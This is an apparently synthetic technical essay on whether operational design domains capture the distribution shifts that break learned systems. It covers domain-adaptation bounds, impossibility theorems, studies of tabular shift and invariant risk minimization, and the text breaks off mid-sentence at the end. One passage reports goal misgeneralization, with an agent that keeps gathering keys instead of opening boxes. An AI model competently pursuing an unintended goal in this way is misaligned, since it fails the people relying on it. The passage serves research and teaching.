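# Whether observable operating conditions can capture the shifts that break learned behaviour

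## Operating conditions, distribution shift and two ways learned behaviour fails

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. The term comes from automated driving, where a typical ODD specifies road types, weather, times of day and speeds. Engineers in aviation and rail have since adopted it, and some researchers want similar specifications for general-purpose AI.

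ODDs matter most for learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from written rules. Nobody can tell by inspecting such a system what it will do with an unfamiliar input, so its developers test it under certain conditions and then restrict it to those conditions. The system's safety then depends on whether the listed conditions account for the factors that make it fail.

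### What an ODD contains

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016 and first issued in 2014. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, by Ryan and McDermid, quotes it in full. An ODD consists of the operating conditions for which a driving system or one of its features is specifically designed. These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. Standardland's *ODD* gives two examples. One is a feature for access-controlled freeways only, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. The other is a vehicle that stays within a fixed area and drives only in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

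ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), has a much longer list. Its top level has three groups, and the quantities under them are the declared variables, which engineers use to write an ODD.

| Group | Some declared variables | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements | road type, lane markings, junctions, geofenced zones | motorways with clear lane markings |
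| Environmental conditions | temperature, wind, rain, snow, light, connectivity | daylight, rain below 2.5 mm per hour |
| Dynamic elements | other road users, the vehicle itself | up to 70 km/h when dry, 40 km/h in rain |

Developers may add their own variables but must supply an objective measure for each. In the safety argument that the University of York recommends, they then show that the vehicle drives safely while the operating conditions hold, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state by handing control to a human or coming to a minimal-risk stop. If they cannot show this, they may have to narrow the conditions.

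ISO concedes that in practice an ODD "will not be exhaustive enough to cover all attributes or occurrences" in the place where the vehicle drives, so it asks for fallback manoeuvres at the boundary. But a fallback starts only when a declared variable crosses its limit. Under another ISO rule, naming a zone in an ODD includes everything inside that zone unless the developer explicitly excludes it. An unforeseen hazard on a street inside the geofence is therefore inside the ODD, and the vehicle has no boundary to detect that would trigger a fallback.

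### Kinds of shift and kinds of failure

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. For example, a shift occurs when a hospital starts using a classifier trained on scans from another hospital with a different scanner.

In a covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common while the right answer for each input stays the same. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that correctly recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its overall accuracy depends on the mix of animals, even though its accuracy on each animal stays the same. It scores 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, and 86% if those proportions are reversed. With Germany's actual mix of roughly three dogs to four cats, it scores 90.7%.

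Other shifts change the correct response to the same input. Turning right at a red light is legal in most of the United States but generally illegal in New York City, so a car that moves there needs to respond differently to the same image. Covariate shift, in which only the distribution of inputs changes, seems easier to handle, but domain-adaptation bounds, which are theorems that limit a model's error after a shift, give no useful guarantee from the assumption of covariate shift alone.

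A latent variable is anything that affects the system's performance but is not among the declared variables. It can be as easy to measure as air temperature, which is the example in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes a hypothetical learned component for take-off whose ODD has just two parameters, altitude and airspeed, with airspeed given as a Mach number (its ratio to the local speed of sound). A reading of Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet is within the permitted ranges, but if the air is warmer than it was when engineers collected the training data, the component can produce the response appropriate to Mach 0.225. The paper calls such inputs "novelty" data, meaning inputs that fall within the ODD as written but would fall outside it if the engineers had included one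 more parameter.

Kaakai and colleagues add that monitoring in operation may not catch novelty data, because engineers who could detect the relevant feature would already have made it a parameter. This inference seems hasty. Aircraft carry thermometers, and the engineers in the example left temperature out because they overlooked it or assumed that it would not vary. Monitoring is impossible without a sensor for the feature, but not when engineers merely failed to consider it. Kaakai and colleagues are more convincing when they observe that engineers generally discover such data in testing or from service records, and then add a parameter to the ODD.

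The failures that follow a shift also differ in kind. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, distinguish capability misgeneralization, in which the system acts incompetently after the shift, from goal misgeneralization, in which it stays competent but pursues a goal other than the intended one. A car that learned to drive on dry roads and weaves across its lane in snow shows capability misgeneralization. For goal misgeneralization they cite an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who rewarded a game-playing agent for opening boxes, each of which used up one key. In training there were more boxes than keys. In testing there were more keys than boxes, and the agent skilfully went on gathering keys, most of which no longer opened anything. (An agent in the platform game CoinRun is the better-known case.)

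The distinction matters because a remedy for incompetence can make the effects of a wrong goal worse. Ngo and colleagues describe a system that plans using one learned part to predict the result of each action and another to score the results. Better predictions should reduce capability misgeneralization. But if the scores are systematically biased, better predictions also make the system more effective at reaching the wrong outcome.

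The key-gathering agent also shows how hard it can be to list the relevant operating conditions. The ratio of keys to boxes is easy to measure. But as long as boxes outnumbered keys, gathering keys and opening boxes required nearly the same behaviour, so the training results gave the experimenters no reason to list that ratio.

### When a list of conditions is enough

Suppose a system's failure rate in tests is acceptable, and the operator then keeps every declared variable within its stated range. Will the failure rate in use stay near the tested one?

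Write z for the declared variables and u for everything else that matters. Let ℓ(z,u) be the failure rate when both are given, where failure means falling short of what the designers intended, so that incompetence and wrong goals both count. Let Q be the frequencies in use, with Q(u|z) for how often each u occurs among situations whose declared variables equal z. Then

expected failure in use = Σ_z Σ_u Q(z) Q(u|z) ℓ(z,u).

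Replacing Q with P, the frequencies in testing, gives the expected failure in tests. The two sums differ only in their weights. The function ℓ is the same in both because u covers everything outside the list, including the local traffic law.

An ODD restricts z, by making Q(z) zero outside the permitted set. It leaves Q(u|z) free. To see how much that matters, suppose the operator goes further than any ODD requires and matches the declared variables to the tests exactly, so that Q(z) = P(z). The failure rate in use then differs from the tested rate by

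Σ_z P(z) Σ_u [Q(u|z) − P(u|z)] ℓ(z,u).

This gap is zero if the distribution of u given z stays the same, because every bracket is then zero. It is also zero if failure does not depend on u, because ℓ is then constant for each z and the brackets for that z sum to zero. Changes in opposite directions could also cancel by chance. So a list of conditions suffices if, given those conditions, the unlisted variables have the same distribution in use as in testing or do not affect failure.

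When either condition holds, each z has a stable failure rate, so a change in the mix of declared conditions can be handled by reweighting alone. Wiesbrock reconciles the two testers with their cats and dogs in this way. The wider proposal, worked out for obstacle detection on railways, is to attach a probability to every branch of an ODD and draw test cases in those proportions. This would fill a gap, because an ordinary ODD lists permitted conditions without their frequencies. The probabilities help with Q(z), but they help with Q(u|z) only to the extent that someone has already moved parts of u onto the list of declared conditions.

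Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the distribution of situations in deployment defines the population to which a safety claim applies. On that view, "safe in dry daylight" is an incomplete claim, because a test result supports it only for the mix of other conditions that happened to be on the test routes.

### An invented example

The following numbers are made up. A car drives in dry daylight, the only conditions its ODD lists. It fails in 0.1% of ordinary scenes and in 50% of scenes that contain a particular rare feature. The feature appears in 1 scene in 10,000 on the test routes and 1 in 100 in a new city.

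| Per 100,000 scenes | Test routes | New city |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with the feature | 10 | 1,000 |
| Failures in those scenes | 5 | 500 |
| Failures in ordinary scenes | about 100 | 99 |
| Overall failure rate | about 0.105% | 0.599% |

Failure becomes nearly six times as common while every declared variable stays the same. The rise equals the change in the feature's frequency multiplied by the gap between the two failure rates:

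(0.01 − 0.0001) × (0.5 − 0.001) = 0.0099 × 0.499 ≈ 0.00494,

or about 0.494 percentage points. This is a pure covariate shift, since the right way to handle each scene is the same in both places. Nor is 0.599% a ceiling. The ODD places no limit on the feature's frequency, so the only failure rate it guarantees in dry daylight is the worst one, 50%.

The test team could easily have missed the feature. In 10,000 test scenes they should expect to see it once, and they have about a 37% chance of never seeing it. The chance that none of their recorded failures involves it is about 61%.

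Adding the feature to the list makes what changed between the cities a declared variable. It splits the dry-daylight category in two, with failure rates of 0.1% without the feature and 50% with it, and these rates hold in both cities. The operator can count how often the feature occurs in the new city and predict the 0.599% failure rate before carrying any passengers. Alternatively, the operator can exclude scenes with the feature, which brings failures in the remaining scenes back to 0.1% in either city. The car must then stop or hand over control in 1 scene in 100, compared with 1 in 10,000 on the test routes. Exclusion also requires a detector. If the detector misses a tenth of the scenes with the feature, the car still fails in about 0.149% of all scenes, well above the tested rate.

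Regulators are now dealing with the new-city problem. In June 2026 a United Nations vehicle-standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that they set common safety requirements and a shared method of validation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a draft passage of the accompanying guidance on moving a vehicle to a new area within its existing ODD. Under the draft, the developer might not need to modify the ODD if the conditions and environment in the new area have been considered. This addresses the new-city problem only if "considered" covers Q(u|z) as well as z. A developer who compared the two cities only on weather, road type and speed limits would find no difference.

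Ryan and McDermid doubt that longer lists of conditions will solve this. People write ODDs in terms of what people find difficult, such as fog or rain, but quite different things may be difficult for a neural network, which processes arrays of numbers. In their example, an object-recognition program labelled a piece of street art on a building as a bus. Ryan and McDermid expect that adding conditions and training data will at best "plug a few more holes", and might also create false confidence. They would rather probe the trained model to find out where it works, though they are unsure how feasible that would be. Their short position paper gives examples but no measurements. Still, the mismatch they describe would explain why the variables that affect a model's behaviour so often end up in u.

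How often that happens, and whether anyone could have prevented it, is an empirical matter. Three questions make the cases comparable:

1. Was the input inside the stated conditions?
2. What had changed since training or testing?
3. Could someone have listed the variable beforehand, only afterwards, or not at all?

The third needs care because almost any variable looks obvious once it has caused a failure, and ISO's scheme can always be extended to include it then. "Beforehand" has to mean that people already had a reason to suspect the variable, from physics, earlier failures or the test data. Air temperature clearly qualifies, since the speed of sound depends on it. The ratio of keys to boxes is more doubtful. The experimenters varied it because they already suspected that the agent might have learned the wrong goal.

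## Two interleaved sets of points: what the domain-adaptation bounds guarantee

An ODD describes a situation by a few declared variables. Suppose the engineers instead had the complete inputs that the system will receive in its new setting, but not the correct answers. Machine-learning researchers call learning under these conditions unsupervised domain adaptation. The learning algorithm gets labelled examples (inputs with their correct answers) from a training domain, such as one hospital, but only inputs from the deployment domain, such as another hospital. It has to produce a model that makes few errors in the deployment domain.

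Anyone who has the full inputs can usually work out the declared variables from them, but not the other way round. So where the full inputs are not enough for a guarantee, the declared variables will not be enough either.

### The bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard guarantee for this problem. It covers tasks with two possible answers, 0 and 1. Training picks one model from a class H, which the engineers choose in advance. For every model h in H,

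deployment error of h ≤ training-domain error of h + ½d + λ.

The training-domain error is the share of wrong answers that h gives in the training domain, which ordinary testing measures.

The quantity d is the HΔH-divergence (read "H delta H"), a measure of how different the two sets of inputs look to models in H. Take two models from H and find the inputs on which they disagree. Such inputs make up some share of the training domain and some share of the deployment domain. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those shares that any pair of models can produce:

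d = 2 × max over h, h′ in H of |Pr_train(h ≠ h′) − Pr_deploy(h ≠ h′)|.

The divergence ranges from 0 to 2 and doesn't depend on the correct labels. A difference between the domains counts only if it changes how often some pair of models in H disagree.

The last term, λ, is the ideal joint error, which is the smallest sum of training-domain error and deployment-domain error that any single model in H can reach. If λ is small, at least one model in H works well in both domains.

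The proof takes a few lines. Let h* be the model that reaches λ. Whenever h is wrong, either h* is wrong too or h disagrees with h*, so

deployment error of h ≤ deployment error of h* + deployment disagreement between h and h*.

By the definition of d, the two models disagree in deployment at most ½d more often than in training. And wherever they disagree in training, one of them is wrong, so

training disagreement between h and h* ≤ training-domain error of h + training-domain error of h*.

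Adding these up gives the bound, since the two errors of h* sum to λ.

Engineers can estimate d from unlabelled inputs. They mix inputs from both domains and train a second classifier to tell which domain each came from. If the best such classifier has error rates that sum to s, the divergence is 2(1 − s). Guessing gives s = 1 and a divergence of 0, and perfect separation gives 2. (For the HΔH version, the classifier must be one that marks where two models in H disagree.)

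A finite sample adds a correction to the bound, and this correction shrinks as the sample grows. For the simple threshold models used below, it is about 0.19 at 95% confidence with 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each domain, and about 0.02 with a million. A more awkward problem is that finding the classifier that best separates the domains is computationally intractable for most model classes. Engineers have to settle for a good one, and if it separates the domains less well than the best one would, they underestimate the divergence.

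No similar method works for λ, because it depends on the error of h* in deployment, and measuring that error requires deployment labels, which nobody has. Stavropoulos (2026) confirms in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that λ still cannot in general be estimated without these labels. Anyone who quotes the bound as a safety guarantee is therefore assuming that λ is small.

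### Six odd points and six even points

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which that assumption fails and the failure can't be detected from the inputs. The example uses twelve points on a line, numbered 0 to 11. The training domain is the six odd points, where the right answer is always 0, and the deployment domain is the six even points, where it is always 1.

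| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | deployment | training | deployment | training | … | deployment | training |
| Right answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … | 1 | 0 |

This is a covariate shift, so the same rule labels even points 1 and odd points 0 in both domains. The models are threshold classifiers, each of which outputs 1 to the left of its cut on the line and 0 to the right.

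Two threshold classifiers disagree exactly on the points between their cuts. Any unbroken run of points contains equal numbers of odd and even points, or one more of one kind than the other. The share of the odd points that falls in the run therefore differs from the share of the even points by at most 1/6, and the divergence is 2 × 1/6 = 1/3.

If k odd points lie to the left of the cut, the model answers 1 on those points and gets them wrong, so its training-domain error is k/6. Either k or k + 1 even points also lie to the left. The model gets the remaining even points wrong, so its deployment error is (6 − k)/6 or (5 − k)/6. The two errors sum to 1 or 5/6 wherever the cut goes, so λ, the smallest possible sum, is 5/6.

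Now take the rule "always 0", which puts the cut at the far left. It has a training-domain error of 0 and a deployment error of 1. The bound gives

0 + ½ × 1/3 + 5/6 = 1,

which is the true deployment error. A cut between positions 0 and 1 would fit the training data equally well and is only slightly better in deployment, where it gets five of the six points wrong.

With n points in each set, the divergence is 2/n and λ is (n − 1)/n. At n = 1,000 the divergence is only 0.002, so a threshold classifier can barely distinguish the two domains. "Always 0" is still right on every training point and wrong on every deployment point. The paper approximates the divergence as ξ and λ as 1 − ξ, where ξ is the spacing between neighbouring points. In its drawing, which has six points in each set, ξ is 2/23, so these formulas would give 0.087 and 0.913 instead of 0.333 and 0.833. The argument still holds,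 because under either set of formulas the divergence goes to 0 and λ to 1 as the points get closer together.

The result depends on the choice of models. Suppose H also contained the rule "1 on even points, 0 on odd points". That rule is right everywhere, so λ drops to 0. But it disagrees with "always 0" on every even point and no odd point, so the divergence rises to its maximum of 2. The bound for "always 0" is still 1, and the model is as bad as before, but the problem now shows up in the divergence, which can be estimated from unlabelled inputs. Adding a latent variable to the list of declared variables has a similar effect. But a very rich class of models can separate almost any two sets of real inputs, even when they differ only in harmless ways, and a large divergence is then weak evidence that a model will fail.

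### Two labellings that no algorithm can tell apart

Threshold classifiers are crude, but Ben-David, Luu and their co-authors proved that no algorithm can reliably adapt by studying the unlabelled deployment points. They considered three assumptions: covariate shift, a small divergence and a small λ.

| What holds | Enough for a guarantee? |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift and small divergence | No |
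| Covariate shift and small λ | No |
| Small divergence and small λ | Yes, by the bound |

To see why a small divergence is not enough, suppose the odd training points still have the answer 0, while the even points all have the answer 1 in one possible world and 0 in another. The algorithm receives the same data in both worlds, so whatever it answers on an even point is right in one and wrong in the other. Its deployment errors in the two worlds therefore sum to 1, and in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time. The formal theorem allows for chance in the samples: for any algorithm and any sample sizes, there is a labelling on which the error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

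Nobody can estimate λ from inputs alone, because the same pair of worlds produces identical data but different values of λ. If the even points have the answer 0, "always 0" makes no errors in either domain and λ is 0. If they have the answer 1, λ is 5/6.

The theorem about small λ uses a different example. Training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the right answer is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 elsewhere. All deployment inputs lie above 0.9. Ordinary training puts the cut at 0.7, with 1 below and 0 above, because this gets only the top tenth of the training inputs wrong, while "always 1" gets a fifth wrong. The trained model therefore answers 0 to every deployment input. Reweighting the training examples to resemble the deployment inputs leaves only the top tenth, where the training answers are all 1, so training on the reweighted examples produces "always 1".

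Reweighting turns a model that is always wrong into one that is always right if the deployment answers are 1, and does the reverse if they are 0. λ is small in both cases, at 0.2 and 0.1, and neither the training data nor the unlabelled inputs show which case holds. Ben-David and colleagues interleave the points above 0.9, as in the twelve-point example, so that both cases are consistent with an unchanging rule. Reweighting worked for the testers' cats and dogs because each animal had a stable failure rate, but the engineer has no such evidence about the deployment points. Stavropoulos raises the related worry that reweighting can increase λ by any amount without the increase being observable.

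These constructions are somewhat artificial, because the unchanging rule holds only because the two domains never share an input on which it could be tested. Ben-David and colleagues reply that one can give every missing point a tiny probability of appearing in training. If the even points together had a probability of one in a million, a training set of 10,000 examples would have about a 1% chance of containing any of them. A large enough training set would still include the missing points and their answers. But the complaint also applies to real data. Two photographs taken in different cities practically never match pixel for pixel, so almost any pattern of right answers is compatible with the claim that identical inputs get identical answers. Even if a developer is right that the correct response to each scene is the same everywhere, that gives no assurance about the model.

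*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep-learning theory, gives a shorter version of the argument. If deployment includes a region of inputs absent from training, and nothing constrains the right answers there, two deployment problems can agree on all the training data and differ across the whole region, so no algorithm that learns only from the training domain can do well on both.

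### Where this leaves a list of conditions

We can turn the twelve points into an ODD by dividing the line into six cells of two neighbouring points each (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on) and using the cell as the declared variable. Each cell holds one sixth of the training domain and one sixth of the deployment domain, so the declared variable has the same distribution in both. Within each cell, however, the training point is always odd and the deployment point is always even. In the notation of the previous section, Q(z) = P(z), but Q(u|z) puts all its weight where P(u|z) puts none. The failure rate of "always 0" therefore rises from 0 in tests to 1 in use.

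Every deployment input is inside the stated conditions. The change is in whether the position is odd or even, which anyone could measure. It is less clear whether anyone could have listed this condition beforehand, because every training point is odd and the data therefore contain no comparison that would make oddness look important. Several environments with different mixes of odd and even points might have supplied one. Someone who compared the unlabelled deployment points with the training points would quickly notice the difference if they thought to look for that kind of pattern, but without labels they could not know whether it mattered.

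Coarse descriptions can also create the problem where it did not exist. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with training inputs between −1 and 0, where the answer is 1 in the upper half, and deployment inputs between 1 and 2, where the answer is 1 in the lower half. The rule "answer 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" is right in both domains, so λ is 0. Shifting both sets of inputs onto the interval from 0 to 1 makes the two domains look identical, and the divergence is 0. But the upper half now needs the answer 1 in training and 0 in deployment, and the lower half needs the reverse. Every rule that uses only the new description therefore gets each point wrong in exactly one domain, and λ rises to 1.

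An ODD is a coarse description of the same kind, but in Zhao and colleagues' example the model receives only the coarse description, whereas a car's model receives the whole image. Describing the scene as "dry daylight, urban road" therefore removes information for the people who decide whether two cities are similar enough, but not for the model.

### What the theorems leave open

The impossibility theorems concern the worst case. The labelling that makes an algorithm fail may be a strange one, and in most practical tasks neighbouring inputs have the same answer far more often than different ones. The theorems show that the inputs and an unchanging rule are not enough to guarantee success, but not that failure is common.

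They also assume that nobody obtains a single right answer from deployment. In the pair of worlds above, one labelled even point is enough to tell which world is real. More generally, Ben-David and colleagues analysed training on a mixture that gives weight α to errors on labelled deployment examples and 1 − α to errors on training-domain examples. The mixed error then differs from the deployment error by at most

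(1 − α)(½d + λ).

Giving the deployment examples more weight makes the difference between the domains matter less. But a small set of deployment examples gives a noisy estimate, so the best α depends on how many there are. This suggests that a modest labelled test in the new city is more useful to an operator than a much longer description of the city.

A small divergence and a small λ are together sufficient, with no further assumption about covariate shift. This combination may well be common. Engineers often have outside reasons to think λ is small. For example, if people with ordinary training can read scans from both hospitals by the same criteria, some model probably can too. But this is a judgment about the task, and an ODD has no entry for it.

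Testable learning with distribution shift is a different approach from recent theory. An algorithm receives labelled training data and unlabelled deployment inputs, then either outputs a model with a guarantee or rejects the deployment data. It must accept the data if the two sets of inputs have the same distribution. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends this approach to neural networks without assumptions about the deployment distribution. When the training inputs are bounded, its algorithms match the best known running times for ordinary learning.

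Refusal deals with the divergence, and λ stays in the guarantee. In the standard definition that Stavropoulos gives, acceptance promises a deployment error of at most

λ + (training-domain error of the best model in H) + a small margin.

An algorithm could meet this guarantee on the interleaved points while being wrong on five deployment points in six, because λ is 5/6. Stavropoulos's own result is an improved training target that removes the best model's training-domain error from the bound. If the two domains are identical and the best model errs 5% of the time, λ is 10%, so the older guarantee allows an error of 15% and the new one allows 10%. The improvement makes no difference on the interleaved points, where the best training-domain error is already 0. Sixteen years after the impossibility theorems, the bound still contains the term that depends on missing labels.

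### How real shifts behave

Whether this matters in practice depends on what real shifts are like. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied five tabular datasets, in which each row describes a person, taxi ride or traffic accident by a few recorded features. They trained models in one place or period and tested them in another, using 22 methods and more than 86,000 configurations. To explain each loss of accuracy, they compared accuracy in the two domains on the kinds of inputs that occur in both. Any loss that remains on these shared inputs comes from a changed relation between the recorded features and the right answer, not from a changed mix of inputs.

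| Task | Shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share from a changed input–answer relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Income above $50,000 | California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% |
| Moved home in the past year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
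| Severe traffic accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income above $50,000 | younger to older people, same state | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues chose these pairs to illustrate different patterns, and they made the last one artificially by changing the mix of ages, so their broader count is more informative. In 87.2% of the 169 pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, a change in the relation between inputs and answers accounted for over half of the loss. (The paper's introduction gives 80% for pairs "primarily" due to such changes.) The count includes only pairs with large drops, so it describes the causes of those drops, not how often a move between places leads to one.

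Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features are the reason, and they tested one. Using labelled data from Puerto Rico, they found that models from the two places disagreed most on college-educated workers in fields such as management, business and education. They guessed that language might matter in those jobs, so they added each person's English proficiency from the census survey. The drop from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. With this feature included, the relation between features and income was much the same in both places.

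This case supports the hope that engineers can extend a list until it covers the shift. The survey already contained the missing variable, and anyone who knew that most Puerto Ricans mainly speak Spanish had a reason to suspect it. But the dataset researchers were using left it out, and they needed labelled data from Puerto Rico to learn where to look. Liu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they applied the same remedy to the move from California to South Dakota. They describe the case study as a heuristic illustration, and it would be a mistake to generalise from the size of the gain.

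*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, a benchmark of 15 tabular tasks, reports a roughly linear relation between a model's accuracy in its training domain and its accuracy after the shift. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that this relation broke down when the link between inputs and answers changed strongly. The loss of accuracy in TableShift is also closely related to how much the overall frequency of each answer changes. That change would be a useful warning sign, but measuring it requires labels from deployment or some substitute for them. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which covers 7,650 shifts between places, starts from the premise that the training data may reveal little about the deployment domain, so it assumes that engineers can obtain some 10 to 100 labelled examples there.

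People usually label a photograph by looking at it, so the pixels contain most of what determines the answer. Liu and colleagues therefore expect strong changes in the input–answer relation to be rarer for images, though they don't measure this. If they are right, image classifiers mostly face covariate shift, the case the impossibility theorems address. But a nine-column census table resembles an ODD more than an image does, because people chose a few quantities to record and left out the rest. In such tables, the answer for a given set of recorded values often changes from place to place.

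Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, offer more encouraging evidence. They used two projects in which laboratories around the world repeated the same psychology experiments, totalling 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. The sites recorded participants' traits, such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. For each pair of sites, Jin and colleagues took the full data from one site and only the participants' recorded traits from the other, then tried to predict the second site's result.

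Intervals adjusted for those traits should have contained the other site's result 95% of the time, but they contained it less often, and sometimes less often than intervals computed without adjusting for any differences. Jin and colleagues cite similar findings by others, including a study of welfare-to-work experiments in which changes in recorded traits explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

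The recorded traits also helped indicate how large the unobserved shift might be. Jin and colleagues measured the observed shift by dividing the difference in each trait's average between the two sites by that trait's standard deviation, then taking the root mean square across traits. They measured the unobserved shift, the difference in the experimental effect that remained after adjustment, on a comparable scale. In most pairs, the unobserved shift was no larger than the observed one. For example, if three traits differed by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, the observed shift would be about 0.22, and the interval would allow for an unexplained change of up to 0.22 in either direction. Intervals built this way reached the intended 95% coverage in most cases and were much narrower than intervals based on the worst possible shift.

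They explain this with a model in which many small, independent accidents make one group of participants differ from another. Such accidents affect recorded and unrecorded traits alike, so the recorded traits serve as a sample of all of them. The explanation fails if somebody changes one thing on purpose, as when one study recruits university students and another recruits only middle-aged people. Jin and colleagues therefore limit their claims to settings like these replication projects, where each laboratory was trying to copy the others.

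An ODD is a deliberate change of this sort. The better it holds the declared variables steady, the smaller the observed shift becomes, however much everything else changes. In the six-cell example, the observed shift is zero even though the unobserved shift is total. To use Jin and colleagues' finding, an operator would need to record some quantities that the ODD leaves free, such as the mix of vehicles on the road or the age of the buildings beside it, and treat a large change in them as a sign that unrecorded things have probably changed too. Their data come from experiments on people, so we can't tell from them how well this would work for a learned system.

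## Coloured digits: when recorded variables can expose a spurious feature

Recording more about where data come from can also help during training. A spurious feature predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. If the training data come from several places or periods, and the source of each example is recorded, engineers can look for features whose relation to the answer differs between sources. Those features are the most likely to fail in a new place or period.

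Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, explain the idea with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most of camels show desert, so a classifier can score well by labelling green landscapes "cow", but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on pasture, and 90% in another's. The link between cows and grass differs between the two countries, while cows have the same shape in both. Each country's photographs form an environment, meaning a group of data collected under the same circumstances.

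### Red and green digits

To test the idea, Arjovsky and colleagues built a task from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave digits from 0 to 4 the provisional label 0 and digits from 5 to 9 the provisional label 1, then flipped a random quarter of these labels to produce the final ones. They coloured images with final label 1 red and those with final label 0 green, except for some that got the opposite colour. These exceptions made up 20% and 10% of images in the two training environments, and 90% in the test environment.

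| How often the feature matches the right answer | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

A model that follows colour is right on 85% of the pooled training images but only 10% of the test images, while one that follows shape is right on 75% of both. Ordinary training minimises errors on the pooled data, so it favours colour. The resulting model scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, while a model given only greyscale images scored 73.0% in the test.

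An ODD for this classifier might be "handwritten digits, coloured red or green". Every test image satisfies it, and about half the images are red in all three environments. The relation between colour and the answer changed, so listing colour from the start would have given no warning. The inputs do contain some evidence of the change, since colour and shape point to the same answer in 67.5% of the training images but only 30% of the test images. But an engineer would have to think of comparing colour with shape, and the comparison would not show which had become unreliable.

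### Keeping only what stays the same

Invariant learning uses the environments to choose between features. It looks for a way of summarising each input, Φ(x), such that the best prediction from the summary is the same in every environment. For the usual measures of error, this means that the average answer among inputs with a given summary,

E[Y | Φ(X) = h],

does not depend on the environment. Shape passes, because it matches the answer 75% of the time in both training environments. Colour fails, because 80% differs from 90%.

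Searching all possible summaries is impractical, so Arjovsky and colleagues train a model f to minimise

Σ_e [ R_e(f) + c × (slope of R_e(w·f) at w = 1)² ].

Here R_e(f) is the model's average loss in environment e, and c is a weight that the engineers choose. The slope measures how that environment's loss would change if all the model's outputs were scaled up or down slightly. A model that follows colour with 85% confidence, the right level for the pooled data, is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second, so both slopes differ from zero and the penalty is positive. The penalty is zero for a model that follows shape with 75% confidence.

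The trained model scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, against a best possible score of 75% from shape alone. Even a fairly small difference between the training environments, 80% against 90%, was enough to protect the model when the relation reversed. However, the formula is only an approximation. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found simple environments with two binary features in which it selects a worse model than ordinary training does.

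The method also requires a record of which environment each image came from, which machine-learning practice often destroys. The handwriting samples behind MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, but they were shuffled so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes.

### Two processes behind one table

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows that, in general, no algorithm can recover missing environment labels from the data. Its example has two binary features, X1 and X2, a binary answer Y, and two environments of equal size. We can think of X1 as shape and X2 as colour.

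In the first process, X1 is stable and matches Y 75% of the time in both environments, while X2 matches Y 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In the second, X2 is stable and matches Y 85% of the time in both environments, while X1 matches Y 80% in one and 70% in the other.

| Which features match Y | X1 stable: environments 1, 2 | X2 stable: environments 1, 2 | Pooled, in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
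| Both | 0.600, 0.675 | 0.680, 0.595 | 0.6375 |
| X1 only | 0.150, 0.075 | 0.120, 0.105 | 0.1125 |
| X2 only | 0.200, 0.225 | 0.170, 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.050, 0.025 | 0.030, 0.045 | 0.0375 |

In the first process, X2 matches Y 85% of the time on average, so the top row, where both features match, has probability 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375. In the second process, X1 matches Y 75% of the time on average, which gives the same probability, 0.85 × 0.75. The environments differ between the two processes, but their averages are identical in every row. Someone with only pooled data therefore cannot tell which process produced the data, however many examples they collect.

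Lin and colleagues prove that this is not a peculiarity of the numbers. Call the stable features X_v, by which they mean the direct causes of the answer, and the spurious ones X_s. For any pooled distribution P(X, Y), they show that another process produces exactly the same distribution but has a different set of stable features, at least one of which was spurious in the original. The proof for one feature of each kind rests on the fact that a joint distribution can be written in either order:

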